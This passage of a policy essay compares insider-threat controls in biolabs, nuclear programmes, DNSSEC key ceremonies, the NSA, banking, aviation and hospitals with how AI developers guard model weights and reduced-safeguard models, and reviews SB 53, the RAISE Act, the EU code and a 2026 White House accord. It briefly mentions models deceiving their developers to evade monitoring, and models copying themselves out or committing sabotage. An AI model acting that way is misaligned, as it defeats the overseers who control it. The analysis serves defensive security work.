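The government tightened its controls on pathogens after the attacks. The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department, now regulates laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to the program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the FBI checks whether each person who requests access is barred under the USA PATRIOT Act. Grounds for exclusion include serious criminal convictions, unlawful drug use and some links to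 terrorism. A database check like this would probably have missed Ivins, who had no criminal record. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his mental health history should have disqualified him from a security clearance.

Laboratories must therefore do more for Tier 1 agents, the pathogens and toxins with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse, such as anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* describes insider threats such as an infiltrator who poses as a researcher, a coerced employee and a legitimate worker whose life changes. Laboratories have to assess people before they get access, keep assessing them afterwards, and give staff ways to report concerns about themselves and each other. A designated official at each laboratory should make the final decision on access.

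The Federal Select Agent Program encourages laboratories to let staff temporarily give up access, for example during a long illness. Laboratories don't have to report these voluntary breaks to the government. AI developers could offer the same option to engineers going through a crisis, who might otherwise hide it for fear of losing their jobs.

HHS's *FSAP Security Risk Assessments FAQs* says that people have access to a pathogen if they possess it or could gain possession of it, so a laboratory has to consider maintenance staff as well as scientists. Under this definition, a data-centre worker who could remove a disk of usable model weights would have access to them, even without permission to read the disk. Applying the definition to weights would avoid much of the argument over which cloud staff Anthropic's standard covers.

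A laboratory can also go wrong when everyone follows the procedure. In 2015, the Army discovered that its Dugway site in Utah had for years sent live anthrax to dozens of laboratories. Staff believed the spores were dead, but the method for killing them was unreliable. A two-person rule would not have caught the error, because a second person with the same instructions would have approved the same shipments.

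### The 2009 debate over a second person in the laboratory

After the FBI named Ivins, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether people who work with dangerous pathogens needed stricter checks. The board responded with *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). It had to balance security against progress in the life sciences. According to slides from an April NSABB meeting, weak controls could help someone misuse a pathogen, but burdensome ones could drive away the researchers who develop vaccines and tests, which are the best defence against both natural outbreaks and attacks.

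A two-person rule would have made it harder to work secretly with pathogens at night, which is what the FBI believed Ivins had done. The second person could also help after an accident, such as a torn protective suit. Nuclear weapons units had worked this way for decades, which showed that it was feasible.

But the rule got little support in the board's discussions. It would have taken a lot of resources, and laboratories with few staff would have struggled to apply it. Suppose six scientists each spend 20 hours a week alone in a high-containment room. A two-person rule would require another 120 hours a week of colleagues' time, so the laboratory would have to double its staff or do about half as much work.

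*Potential Impact of a 2-Person Security Rule on Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory* (LeDuc, Anderson and colleagues, 2009) addresses the contentious question of how a two-person rule affects people in the highest-containment laboratories. Everyone in such a laboratory risks infection, so an unnecessary observer puts one more person in danger.

An observer might also miss the theft. A scientist can take a droplet too small to see and grow it elsewhere. Growing anthrax spores was part of Ivins's job, so a colleague who saw him doing it might not have been suspicious. To notice wrongdoing, the observer would have to understand the experiment well enough to know how much material it needed and where all of it went.

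The board advised against a new national reliability programme because it found too little evidence that such measures stop insiders. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* describes later guidance in which the board did not recommend broad use of two-person rules or video monitoring. Individual laboratories could consider them after assessing their risks and effects.

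A National Research Council committee also examined laboratory security and personnel reliability in 2009. It favoured ranking pathogens by their potential as weapons and concentrating security on the highest-ranked, which the government later did with its Tier 1 category.

The local approach was reasonable for most laboratories, because a second person adds cost and could easily miss someone hiding a droplet. The case for a second person is stronger where someone can make large quantities of a pathogen or dry it into a powder, because this takes longer and is easier to recognise than stealing a sample.

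The board's reluctance is weaker evidence against two-person approval for model weights, because an approver at a desk risks no infection and may need only a few minutes per request. But the approver would still find it difficult to recognise a wrong act.

### Scarce material and copyable models

Nuclear material is the easiest of these things to guard. It is scarce, a thief can't multiply it, and detectors at the exits can pick up its radiation. A theft also reduces the stock, but measurements may not be precise enough to show the loss. A factory that handles a tonne of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% can't rule out that 10 kilograms are missing, which is more than the 8 kilograms that international inspectors treat as enough for a bomb.

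Pathogens are a closer comparison with AI models. A laboratory can count its vials but not the organisms inside them, and a thief can grow a large supply from a tiny sample. But growing a pathogen takes skill, time and equipment, whereas copying model weights takes one command. Copying leaves the original file in place, so an inventory won't reveal the theft unless the company also has a reliable log of who read the file. Stealing a pathogen usually requires someone to enter the laboratory, while an engineer with remote access can try to copy weights from home.

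Unlike a warhead, a model can also be misused by someone who only asks it questions and never takes it. If a tester memorises an answer, a detector at the door won't find it.

AI developers also have far more legitimate users. Nuclear units can keep nearly everyone away from warheads because few jobs require touching one, while AI staff use models all day to write code and do research. If a yearly review like the nuclear one took eight hours of officials' and medical staff's time per person, reviewing 200 people with access to weights would take about one working year. Reviewing the 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms would take more than 200 working years.

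The practices suit weights much better than they suit questions to a model:

| Practice | Model weights | Questions to a model with reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A second person watches the whole task | Yes, for bulk transfers and hardware work | Only for rare, high-risk sessions |
| The second person can recognise a wrong act | Yes, with a written procedure | Yes for a test plan, but often not for one question |
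| An outside authority holds a code | Yes, for encrypted backups | No, because people need access too often |
| Staff count what they hold | Finds missing disks, but not secret copies | No |
| Yearly medical and psychological review | Perhaps, for the few with the widest access | No, for most users |
| Colleagues report worrying behaviour | Yes | Poorly, for remote contractors |

Access tiers and automatic monitoring are more practical than a nuclear-style reliability programme for the many people who only query models. A small group of testers can get dangerous answers that the public can't, so they deserve closer attention. The developer could give them the same ongoing suitability checks as people who work with Tier 1 pathogens, along with the same right to step back from the work without penalty.

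Requiring two people to be present suits the few places where a model is most like physical material. When a technician removes a disk that may hold weights, the second person has one object to watch and a short list of correct steps to follow along with. They can check the serial number, watch the disk go into the shredder and stop the technician from leaving with it. They also need to be able to recognize a swapped disk.

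## Comparison with cryptographic keys, finance, cockpits and hospitals

Most of what an AI developer protects is information or the authority to give an instruction, rather than a physical object like a disk that a guard can watch. The operators of the internet's root key, intelligence agencies, banks, airlines and hospitals have similar things to protect. Researchers have measured how often nurses properly carry out a required second check, but nobody has published such measurements for AI developers.

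### A ceremony for the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can check whether an answer is genuine. The signatures form a chain that leads back to one secret key, the root key signing key. Someone who stole this key and intercepted traffic could pass off false addresses as genuine. Like model weights, the key is data that a thief could copy.

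The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), run by the non-profit ICANN, normally uses the root key only four times a year, to certify the working keys with which the company Verisign signs the root's everyday data. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign sends IANA these keys a month or two ahead, to cover the next calendar quarter. IANA then signs them at a witnessed ceremony.

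A staff member called the ceremony administrator runs the session. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* lets the administrator pass the building's first three security tiers alone, but requires an internal witness in the ceremony room and the safe room. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, two more people, the safe security controllers, open the two safes. One safe holds hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that contain the key and make signatures without revealing it. The other holds the smart cards that activate the modules.

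The cards sit in deposit boxes that need two keys. The administrator has one, and a crypto officer, a volunteer from the internet's technical community, has the other. APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) says that each site has seven crypto officers, any three of whom can activate a module. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* excludes people directly affiliated with Verisign, ICANN or PTI, the ICANN subsidiary that does the work.

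Everyone follows a script. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of these volunteers describes checking the tamper-evident bags, seals and serial numbers. A Verisign representative reads out the request's digital fingerprint from Verisign's own copy, so the others can compare it with the one on the screen. The module then signs the keys, and staff seal the equipment in new bags and lock it away.

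If everyone keeps to their role, using the key takes seven people: the administrator, the witness, two safe controllers and three crypto officers. Three corrupt officers couldn't use their keys on their own, because they couldn't enter the room where the boxes are kept. Corrupt staff could drill the boxes open, but they would have to explain the damage at the next ceremony.

Requiring only three of the seven officers also makes absences manageable. If each officer independently has a 10% chance of missing a ceremony, fewer than three will be available about once in 5,700 ceremonies. If all seven had to attend, more than half of the ceremonies would fail. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires five of a separate group of seven volunteers to restore the key from a backup after a disaster. This is another k-of-n scheme, with a higher threshold because the group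 should almost never have to meet.

The public can also watch the key ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56* (2025) has a recording of the live broadcast from El Segundo, California, on 12 February 2025, and formal audit footage. IANA also publishes scripts, logs and photographs, and *DNSSEC Information* lists independent audit reports on IANA's controls.

ICANN has had to adapt its key ceremonies to disruptions. In February 2020, a safe in El Segundo would not open, which delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later, the pandemic kept the crypto officers at home, so some sent their box keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. Staff then held both keys to those boxes, which weakened the separation between staff and outsiders. ICANN reduced the need to repeat this by signing enough keys for nine months.

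An AI developer could hold similar ceremonies for rare actions, such as restoring an encrypted backup of model weights or changing the list of software allowed to decrypt them. Outside key holders could check the seals and the script without learning trade secrets. But ceremonies are far too slow for daily engineering. The hypothetical company in the section on two-person rules handles 30 sensitive requests a day, as many as the root key ceremonies handle in seven or eight years. A small device can also use a short key without releasing it, but a large model has to be loaded into the memory of many chips.

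### The NSA's two-person rule after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to apply a two-person rule to everyday computer administration. This is closer to an AI developer's problem, because administrators, like the engineers who maintain a developer's servers, often need broad access to keep machines running. Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered NSA systems in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013. The Department of Defense Inspector General later estimated that he had taken about 1.5 million.

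In June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a House committee that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators (The Washington Times, 2013). Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* describes one proposal he was considering, which would require two people with comparable authority and experience to be present before anyone opened highly sensitive data, even for maintenance. Comparable experience and authority would make it easier for each person to notice something wrong and object to it.

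A month later, Alexander said the agency had developed a "two-man rule" requiring two administrators to work simultaneously to reach key information, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013). Applying the rule widely would have taken a lot of staff time. If each of the 1,000 administrators spent one hour of an eight-hour day on work the rule covered, their partners would need another 1,000 hours a day, the full-time work of 125 people.

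The NSA's wider response was a list of 40 security measures called Secure the Net. By June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 were complete. The Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven that dealt with the most powerful users, and reported in August 2016 that the NSA had fully implemented two, partly implemented two and failed to implement three effectively. Two-person control over entry to data centres and machine rooms was one of the two partly implemented measures. Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, which left the equipment exposed to anyone already in the room.

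The NSA also failed to cut the number of privileged users, people with more access than ordinary work requires. It had counted them on a spreadsheet but no longer had it when the auditors asked. After the leak, it took privileges away from some users and made them reapply by email. The auditors thought the NSA should have used the resulting count as the starting point for a reduction. The NSA instead used it as evidence that it had already made one, and the number kept rising afterward.

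The auditors found that the NSA had no plan for checking whether each measure was complete. The agency defended its work as "a good news story", citing how much it had done in a short time on a vast network with changing missions. Speed was a reasonable priority just after a major leak, but the problem lasted long after the emergency.

Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the two-person controls on data centres and equipment rooms were still not properly in place. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) listed the same fault among its significant outstanding findings for the six months to 31 March 2022, almost nine years after Alexander announced the rule. The NSA may have fixed it since, as the inspector general's total of open recommendations fell from 677 in March 2022 to 261 in March 2024.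 But the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024) identifies the old recommendations only by number, so it doesn't show whether this one was closed.

These findings concern entry to rooms, while Alexander had described two administrators working together on a system. There is little public evidence on whether the NSA ever enforced that practice. A computer can be set to block a command until a second administrator approves it, but a door lock doesn't control what two people do once they are inside.

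Anthropic's claim to have reduced standing access to its most sensitive systems is hard to assess for much the same reason as the NSA's claim about privileged users. A developer could make such a claim credible by publishing the number of accounts with standing access before and after the reduction, and every quarter after that, using the same definition each time.

### Barings and the separation of trading from settlement

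Banks rely heavily on separation of duties because someone who makes a bad trade has a reason to hide it. A trader agrees a deal, and back-office settlement staff confirm it, pay for it and record it. They compare the trader's account with a statement from the exchange or the other bank, so a dishonest trader has to deceive a colleague who has a separate source of information.

Nick Leeson controlled both trading and the back office at the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British merchant bank. According to IIA-Australia, a professional body for internal auditors, this let him falsify reports and bypass the bank's checks. He hid losing trades in an error account numbered 88888 and reported profits. At times, Barings credited the Singapore operation with as much as 20% of its published profits.

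The losses eventually reached about £827 million, more than the bank's capital. Administrators took over its parent company on 26 February 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

Pirani's *Case Study* says that Barings managers ignored a warning from an internal audit in July 1994, which found no unauthorised trades but noted that Leeson was both trader and back-office manager. Splitting his job would have meant questioning the source of the bank's best results. Supervision was also confused. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* quotes the official inquiry's finding that "no one in management accepts responsibility" for Leeson's activities from October 1993 to the end of 1994.

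Outside auditors missed the problem too. According to a statement to the House of Commons on the inquiry's report (Hansard, 1995), one auditor had considered the Singapore controls satisfactory, which was hard to reconcile with the lack of separation there. London was paying for the losses without an adequate explanation of what the money was for, and the inquiry thought more thorough tests in London would probably have revealed how little evidence supported Singapore's requests.

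An AI developer could make the same mistake with a star researcher who runs a reduced-safeguard project, manages its permissions and writes the only report on its results. Colleagues may hesitate to interfere if the company's next model depends on that work. The developer should settle who controls the permissions and logs before the project starts, when the decision won't look like an accusation.

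The exchange's statement is the part of the banking system that AI developers most lack. If an engineer copies weights and changes the company's own logs, no trading partner will send a conflicting record. But a developer that rents servers could ask the cloud provider to keep a record of data leaving those servers that the developer's administrators can't edit. A security team could compare the totals in the provider's record with those in the developer's logs every day. A corrupt employee at the provider might be able to alter the provider's record, but would have to alter the developer's too.

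Many banks also require people in sensitive jobs to take two consecutive weeks of leave. Someone else then does the work and may find a fraud that needs daily attention to stay hidden. At an AI developer, compulsory leave might uncover an unauthorised account or a project that keeps querying a helpful-only model. It would do little to expose a one-time theft of model weights, because the thief doesn't need to keep doing anything to hide it.

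### A second person in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, but on this flight the door stopped the captain, the only other person aboard who could have taken over, from getting back in.

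Three days later the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015), a temporary recommendation that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. If one of the two pilots went to the lavatory, a flight attendant would usually take their place. EASA issued the recommendation before investigators had finished their work, and it was never binding.

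The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, objected to the rule in *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016). It argued that such measures should follow from a thorough assessment of threats and risks, and that this crash was extremely rare. The rule also carries risks, since it gives more people access to the cockpit, takes an attendant away from the passengers and means opening a door more often that is meant to stay shut.

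After seeking feedback, EASA relaxed the recommendation in July 2016 and let each airline assess the risks and decide whether to follow it. Claros (2016), in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, called the new guidance "kind of loose". European action after the crash focused instead on pilots' mental health and psychological fitness. 50SkyShades' *SWISS two persons in the cockpit rule to be abolished* reproduces the airline's explanation for dropping the rule, which it had introduced as a precaution.

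EASA reversed its position on 18 May 2026, when *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommended keeping two authorised people in the cockpit at all times as the preferred approach. The main reason this time was the danger of a pilot collapsing while alone. In 2024, a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit, and the aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with nobody in control.

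EASA now says the two-person cockpit rule has shown no new risks that outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out, based on experience in countries that require it, such as the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that kept it voluntarily. It still considers a pilot's collapse or deliberate act very unlikely. Airlines can use a different measure if they document an equivalent level of safety, and the recommendation doesn't cover flights with fewer than two cabin crew.

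A flight attendant can't judge every action a pilot takes, so this rule requires much less of the second person than the nuclear weapons rule does. EASA wants the attendant to operate the door, avoid distracting the pilot and know when to raise an alarm. It allows only qualified flight crew to sit in a pilot's seat, so the attendant can let the other pilot back in without gaining control of the aircraft. The Germanwings descent lasted about ten minutes, so an attendant who reached the door switch might have saved the passengers. An attendant would not have time to do this during a dive close to the ground.

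AI developers could give similar limited powers to whoever is watching a risky test. That person could cut the agent's network connection without permission to use the model, and would need to recognise only a few alarming events. Like session approval, this control suits work with agents better than work in which people only read a model's answers.

EASA's change of mind also suggests that estimates of a two-person rule's benefits should count the accidents it prevents as well as the malicious acts. Malicious pilots are so rare that it is hard to justify the rule by them alone, but a second person in the cockpit can also help when an honest pilot falls ill. AI developers have had more publicly known accidents with agents and test environments than proven thefts of weights, so counting the accidents that a second reviewer prevents would strengthen the case for the rule.

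### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals offer much better evidence on how a second check works in daily use. Many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient gets it, especially if the drug is high-risk or the patient is a child. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "That's five millilitres, isn't it?" and the second agrees.

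Suppose a nurse gets 5% of dose calculations wrong. If a second nurse's mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in at most 0.25% of cases. But if hearing the first answer makes the second nurse repeat 80% of the first nurse's mistakes, both will be wrong in about 4% of cases, according to the shared-cause formula from the section on two-person rules, so the second check removes only about a fifth of the errors.

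Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies, of which ten were observational, two were randomised trials in hospitals and one was a simulated trial. They rated only three as good. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant association and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

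The studies, as the reviewers describe them, measured errors in ways that make the evidence hard to interpret. An older trial covered 129,234 doses on three wards and recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 double-checked doses, compared with 2.98 for single checks. But it relied partly on voluntary reports, which miss many errors. An insulin trial counted errors differently in the two groups, using nurses' anonymous reports for double checks and medical records for single checks.

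The simulated trial tested whether nurses would catch planted errors. With a single check, 9% caught a wrong dose, compared with 33% with a double check. For a wrong drug, the figures were 54% and 100%. The two groups handled different drugs, so the second nurse may not explain the whole difference. Some junior nurses also failed to correct a senior colleague, and an engineer might similarly fail to challenge a manager's request.

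For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers recorded each dose and the type of check as it happened. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared these records with the patient's records to find errors.

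Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Where policy required a double check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. That range is wide partly because so few doses went without a full check, and it leaves room for a moderate benefit. The study also provides almost no evidence on whether independent checks work, because it included only 36 of them.

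Policy didn't require a double check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower when they did, and the errors were potentially less serious. A nurse who asks for help because something looks odd may get a more careful answer than one who needs a signature. But the nurses who asked may have been more careful themselves, and an observational study can't fully separate these explanations.

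The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* argues that a lack of good studies is no reason to abandon independent checks, and recommends using them selectively. That is a fair reading of Koyama and colleagues' review. Westbrook and colleagues' results are a stronger argument against requiring checks everywhere, because checks at the hospital took 6.4 minutes each and were almost never independent.

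Later work helps explain why. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, another systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary as barriers to double-checking. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with opioid drugs, participants completed a median of only one of the seven items in the double check. Only 48% checked the dose, the item completed most often.

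Most approval systems for AI access probably prime approvers by showing them which access the engineer wants and why. A more independent system would first show the approver only the crash report or test plan and ask what access the task needs. Software would then compare that answer with the request. If the approver thought the task needed one diagnostic program and the engineer had asked to read all the weights, someone would have to explain the difference.

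This takes longer than clicking a button. If each approval took 6.4 minutes instead of the three minutes assumed earlier, 30 requests a day would take 800 hours of approvers' time a year instead of 375. A developer could accept that for access to weights, but would probably need quicker checks for routine work. Blind approval also won't expose a thief who has a real crash to fix.

### The industries side by side

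The table compares typical arrangements, including those for nuclear weapons, nuclear plants and pathogens from the previous section.

| Field and asset | Can a thief copy it? | People with access | Independence of the second person | Technical enforcement | Outside inspection | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No | Screened crews and technicians | Qualified, but often from the same unit | Coded locks, separated launch keys | Military inspectors from outside the unit | Test cheating at Malmstrom |
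| Nuclear plants: reactors and fuel | No | Hundreds or more per plant | Colleagues watch one another | Entry controls, radiation detectors | National regulator | Sabotage at Doel |
| Laboratories: pathogens | Yes, by growing more | Usually a small group | Often no second person | Locked rooms and storage | Federal inspectors | Live anthrax shipped from Dugway |
| Internet root key | Yes, if extracted | Seven card holders per site, plus staff | High, with volunteers from outside | Safes, and a device that needs three cards | Auditors and public video | Jammed safe in 2020 |
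| NSA: secret files | Yes | About 1,000 administrators in 2013 | Another administrator | Incomplete room controls | Inspectors general | Two-person entry still deficient in 2022 |
| Banks: authority to trade and pay | No, but one person can misuse it | Traders and settlement staff | High if settlement is separate | Payment limits and dual approval | Auditors and supervisors | Barings |
| Airlines: control of an aircraft | No | Two pilots on most flights | Cabin crew, with a different job | Locked door, but no automatic headcount | Aviation authorities | Germanwings |
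| Hospitals: drugs and doses | No, but errors can recur | Most ward nurses | Low, because most checks are primed | Some systems require two sign-offs | Health regulators | Independent checks for 1% of required doses |
| AI developers: weights and dangerous answers | Yes, both | Undisclosed for weights, but about 50,000 on Anthropic's feedback platforms | Often a coworker | Approval software, with known exceptions | Mostly by invitation | Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap |

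AI developers can't adopt any one of these systems whole, because their asset is easy to copy and many people need to use it. A cryptographic root key is also easy to copy, but very few people handle it. Many hospital staff handle morphine, but they can't copy it or send it over the internet.

When someone requests access to model weights, the approver should have information that the requester doesn't control. Verisign's representative brings a separate copy of the signing request, and a bank's settlement staff get a statement from the exchange. Even an honest coworker who reads only the requester's explanation has much less to check it against. An approver could compare the request with a cloud provider's transfer records, an automatic list of the files an engineer opened, or an outside evaluator's copy of the test plan.

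Software or hardware should also block an action unless the required people approve it. The root key's module cannot sign with only two cards, even if the administrator wants it to, whereas the NSA announced its two-person rule years before it could control all the relevant rooms. But a machine can count approvals more easily than it can judge their quality. Two nurses' sign-offs would look the same whether the second nurse checked independently or was told what to expect.

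In the hospital Westbrook and colleagues studied, nurses completed some form of double check for about 94% of the doses that required one, but only 1% of those doses got an independent check. An inspector who read only the sign-offs would have seen good compliance and missed the problem. If a developer reports two approvals for every request to access weights, that figure likewise doesn't show whether the approvals were independent. Results from the planted requests suggested earlier would be more useful, especially if the person who planted them didn't report to the approvers' manager.

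## Laws, company promises and outside checks

No American law requires an AI developer to have a two-person rule, or to let an outsider test the one it has. The existing laws mostly require developers to write down how they handle insider threats and then do what they wrote. A nuclear plant, by contrast, has to let a regulator's inspectors see how it controls its staff.

| Instrument | Force | Dates | What it asks about insiders |
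|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | A published plan covering theft of weights by insiders and risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding once in force | Signed December 2025, due to take effect January 2027 | Nearly the same as SB 53 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act | Published July 2025 | Background checks, training and sandboxes, among other measures |
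| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed September 2026, with deadlines in December and January | Nothing by name |
| Guide by Delaney and colleagues | Proposal | April 2026 | Numbers of people with each kind of access, screening, monitoring and incidents |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties relevant to insiders apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

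These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law doesn't define "unreleased". The term probably covers any weights a company keeps to itself, even if customers can pay to use the model. On a narrower reading, the duty would end when the model went on sale, even though the weights would be just as useful to a thief.

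The framework must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. The developer must then follow its framework. But as Delaney and colleagues point out, the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a developer could comply by describing weak controls and then operating them.

The definition of catastrophic risk probably leaves out an insider who steers a model through a cyberattack. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, whoever asks for it, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack may meet that condition if an engineer starts a helpful-only agent and leaves it unattended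 for the weekend. But a developer could argue that its plan for internal use needn't cover an engineer who directs the agent throughout the attack.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill's amendments. That makes little sense for weights, because the harm may come months after the theft, when nobody can get the copy back.

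SB 53 has stricter reporting rules for models than for people. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. When an engineer evades the same monitoring, the developer has to report it only if someone is injured or a catastrophe follows. Anthropic apparently had no duty to report its classifier gap either, and disclosed it voluntarily in August.

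Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state should therefore learn something about models the public never sees, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The state can learn from a summary that a developer has a two-person rule, but it is unlikely to learn whether approvers read the requests.

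Staff may be the only people who can tell the state that a summary is wrong. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and developers must give them an anonymous internal channel to raise concerns, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, a serious omission because red-teamers employed by a data vendor were among the people best placed to notice that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off.

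The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic's 2026 security drive must have cost far more than that, so the fine alone won't lead a company to do such work. What may have more effect is the ban on large developers making materially misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A false claim that two people approve every access to weights could therefore break the law.

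### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely. Delaney and colleagues describe the two texts as substantially identical, including the duty to report regularly on internal use. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Like SB 53, it sets no minimum standard for insider controls.

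The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Those duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's original timetable the European Commission could fine providers from August 2026. Delaney and colleagues note that the Act doesn't explicitly settle whether it covers purely internal use.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is more specific about insiders. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to protecting against insider threats, and the code's definition of these includes a model that copies itself out or commits sabotage. The government programmes that Pistillo and colleagues criticised mostly define an insider as a person, which leaves out models.

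The code's measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. The checks also cover anyone with access to the systems that manage those permissions, which would include the administrator who can edit the list of approvers. Many access policies overlook this administrator. Signatories also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and use sandboxes to contain models.

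Signatories must describe to the EU's AI Office all their security measures and how they use a model to develop or oversee other models. This gives European officials more information than the American public has, but the officials still rely on the developer's own account unless they ask for evidence. A background check also can't show what someone will do with approved access a year later.

### The White House accord

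President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page safety accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now taking part as SpaceX). Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although Habryka believes both hold copies of Claude's weights in their data centres. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

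The accord has four layers. Companies set up internal controls on their models. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. Banks use a similar arrangement. This structure would suit insider controls well, since a board committee is one of the few bodies that can investigate a chief executive.

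However, none of the four layers mentions staff access, two-person approval or screening. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the first layer's controls "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking other systems. A company could decide that biosecurity controls include limits on who may use a helpful-only model, but it could also satisfy the wording by monitoring its agents without monitoring the people who run them.

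The companies agreed dates on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
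| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the accord |

The task force's deadlines also concern the behaviour of models. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's description of controls meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." The task force had asked for incident reports in October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes these as reports of rogue behaviour by AI, so they may not cover a dishonest engineer.

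Each company must hire its auditor at least a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor would test, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The company also pays the auditor and writes the standards. This arrangement is normal in finance, but outside auditors still missed Leeson's control of both trading and settlement at Barings. An AI auditor should therefore report to the board committee and choose its own samples. The companies could still add access controls to their minimum standards before 31 January without changing the accord.

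### How specific the companies' promises are

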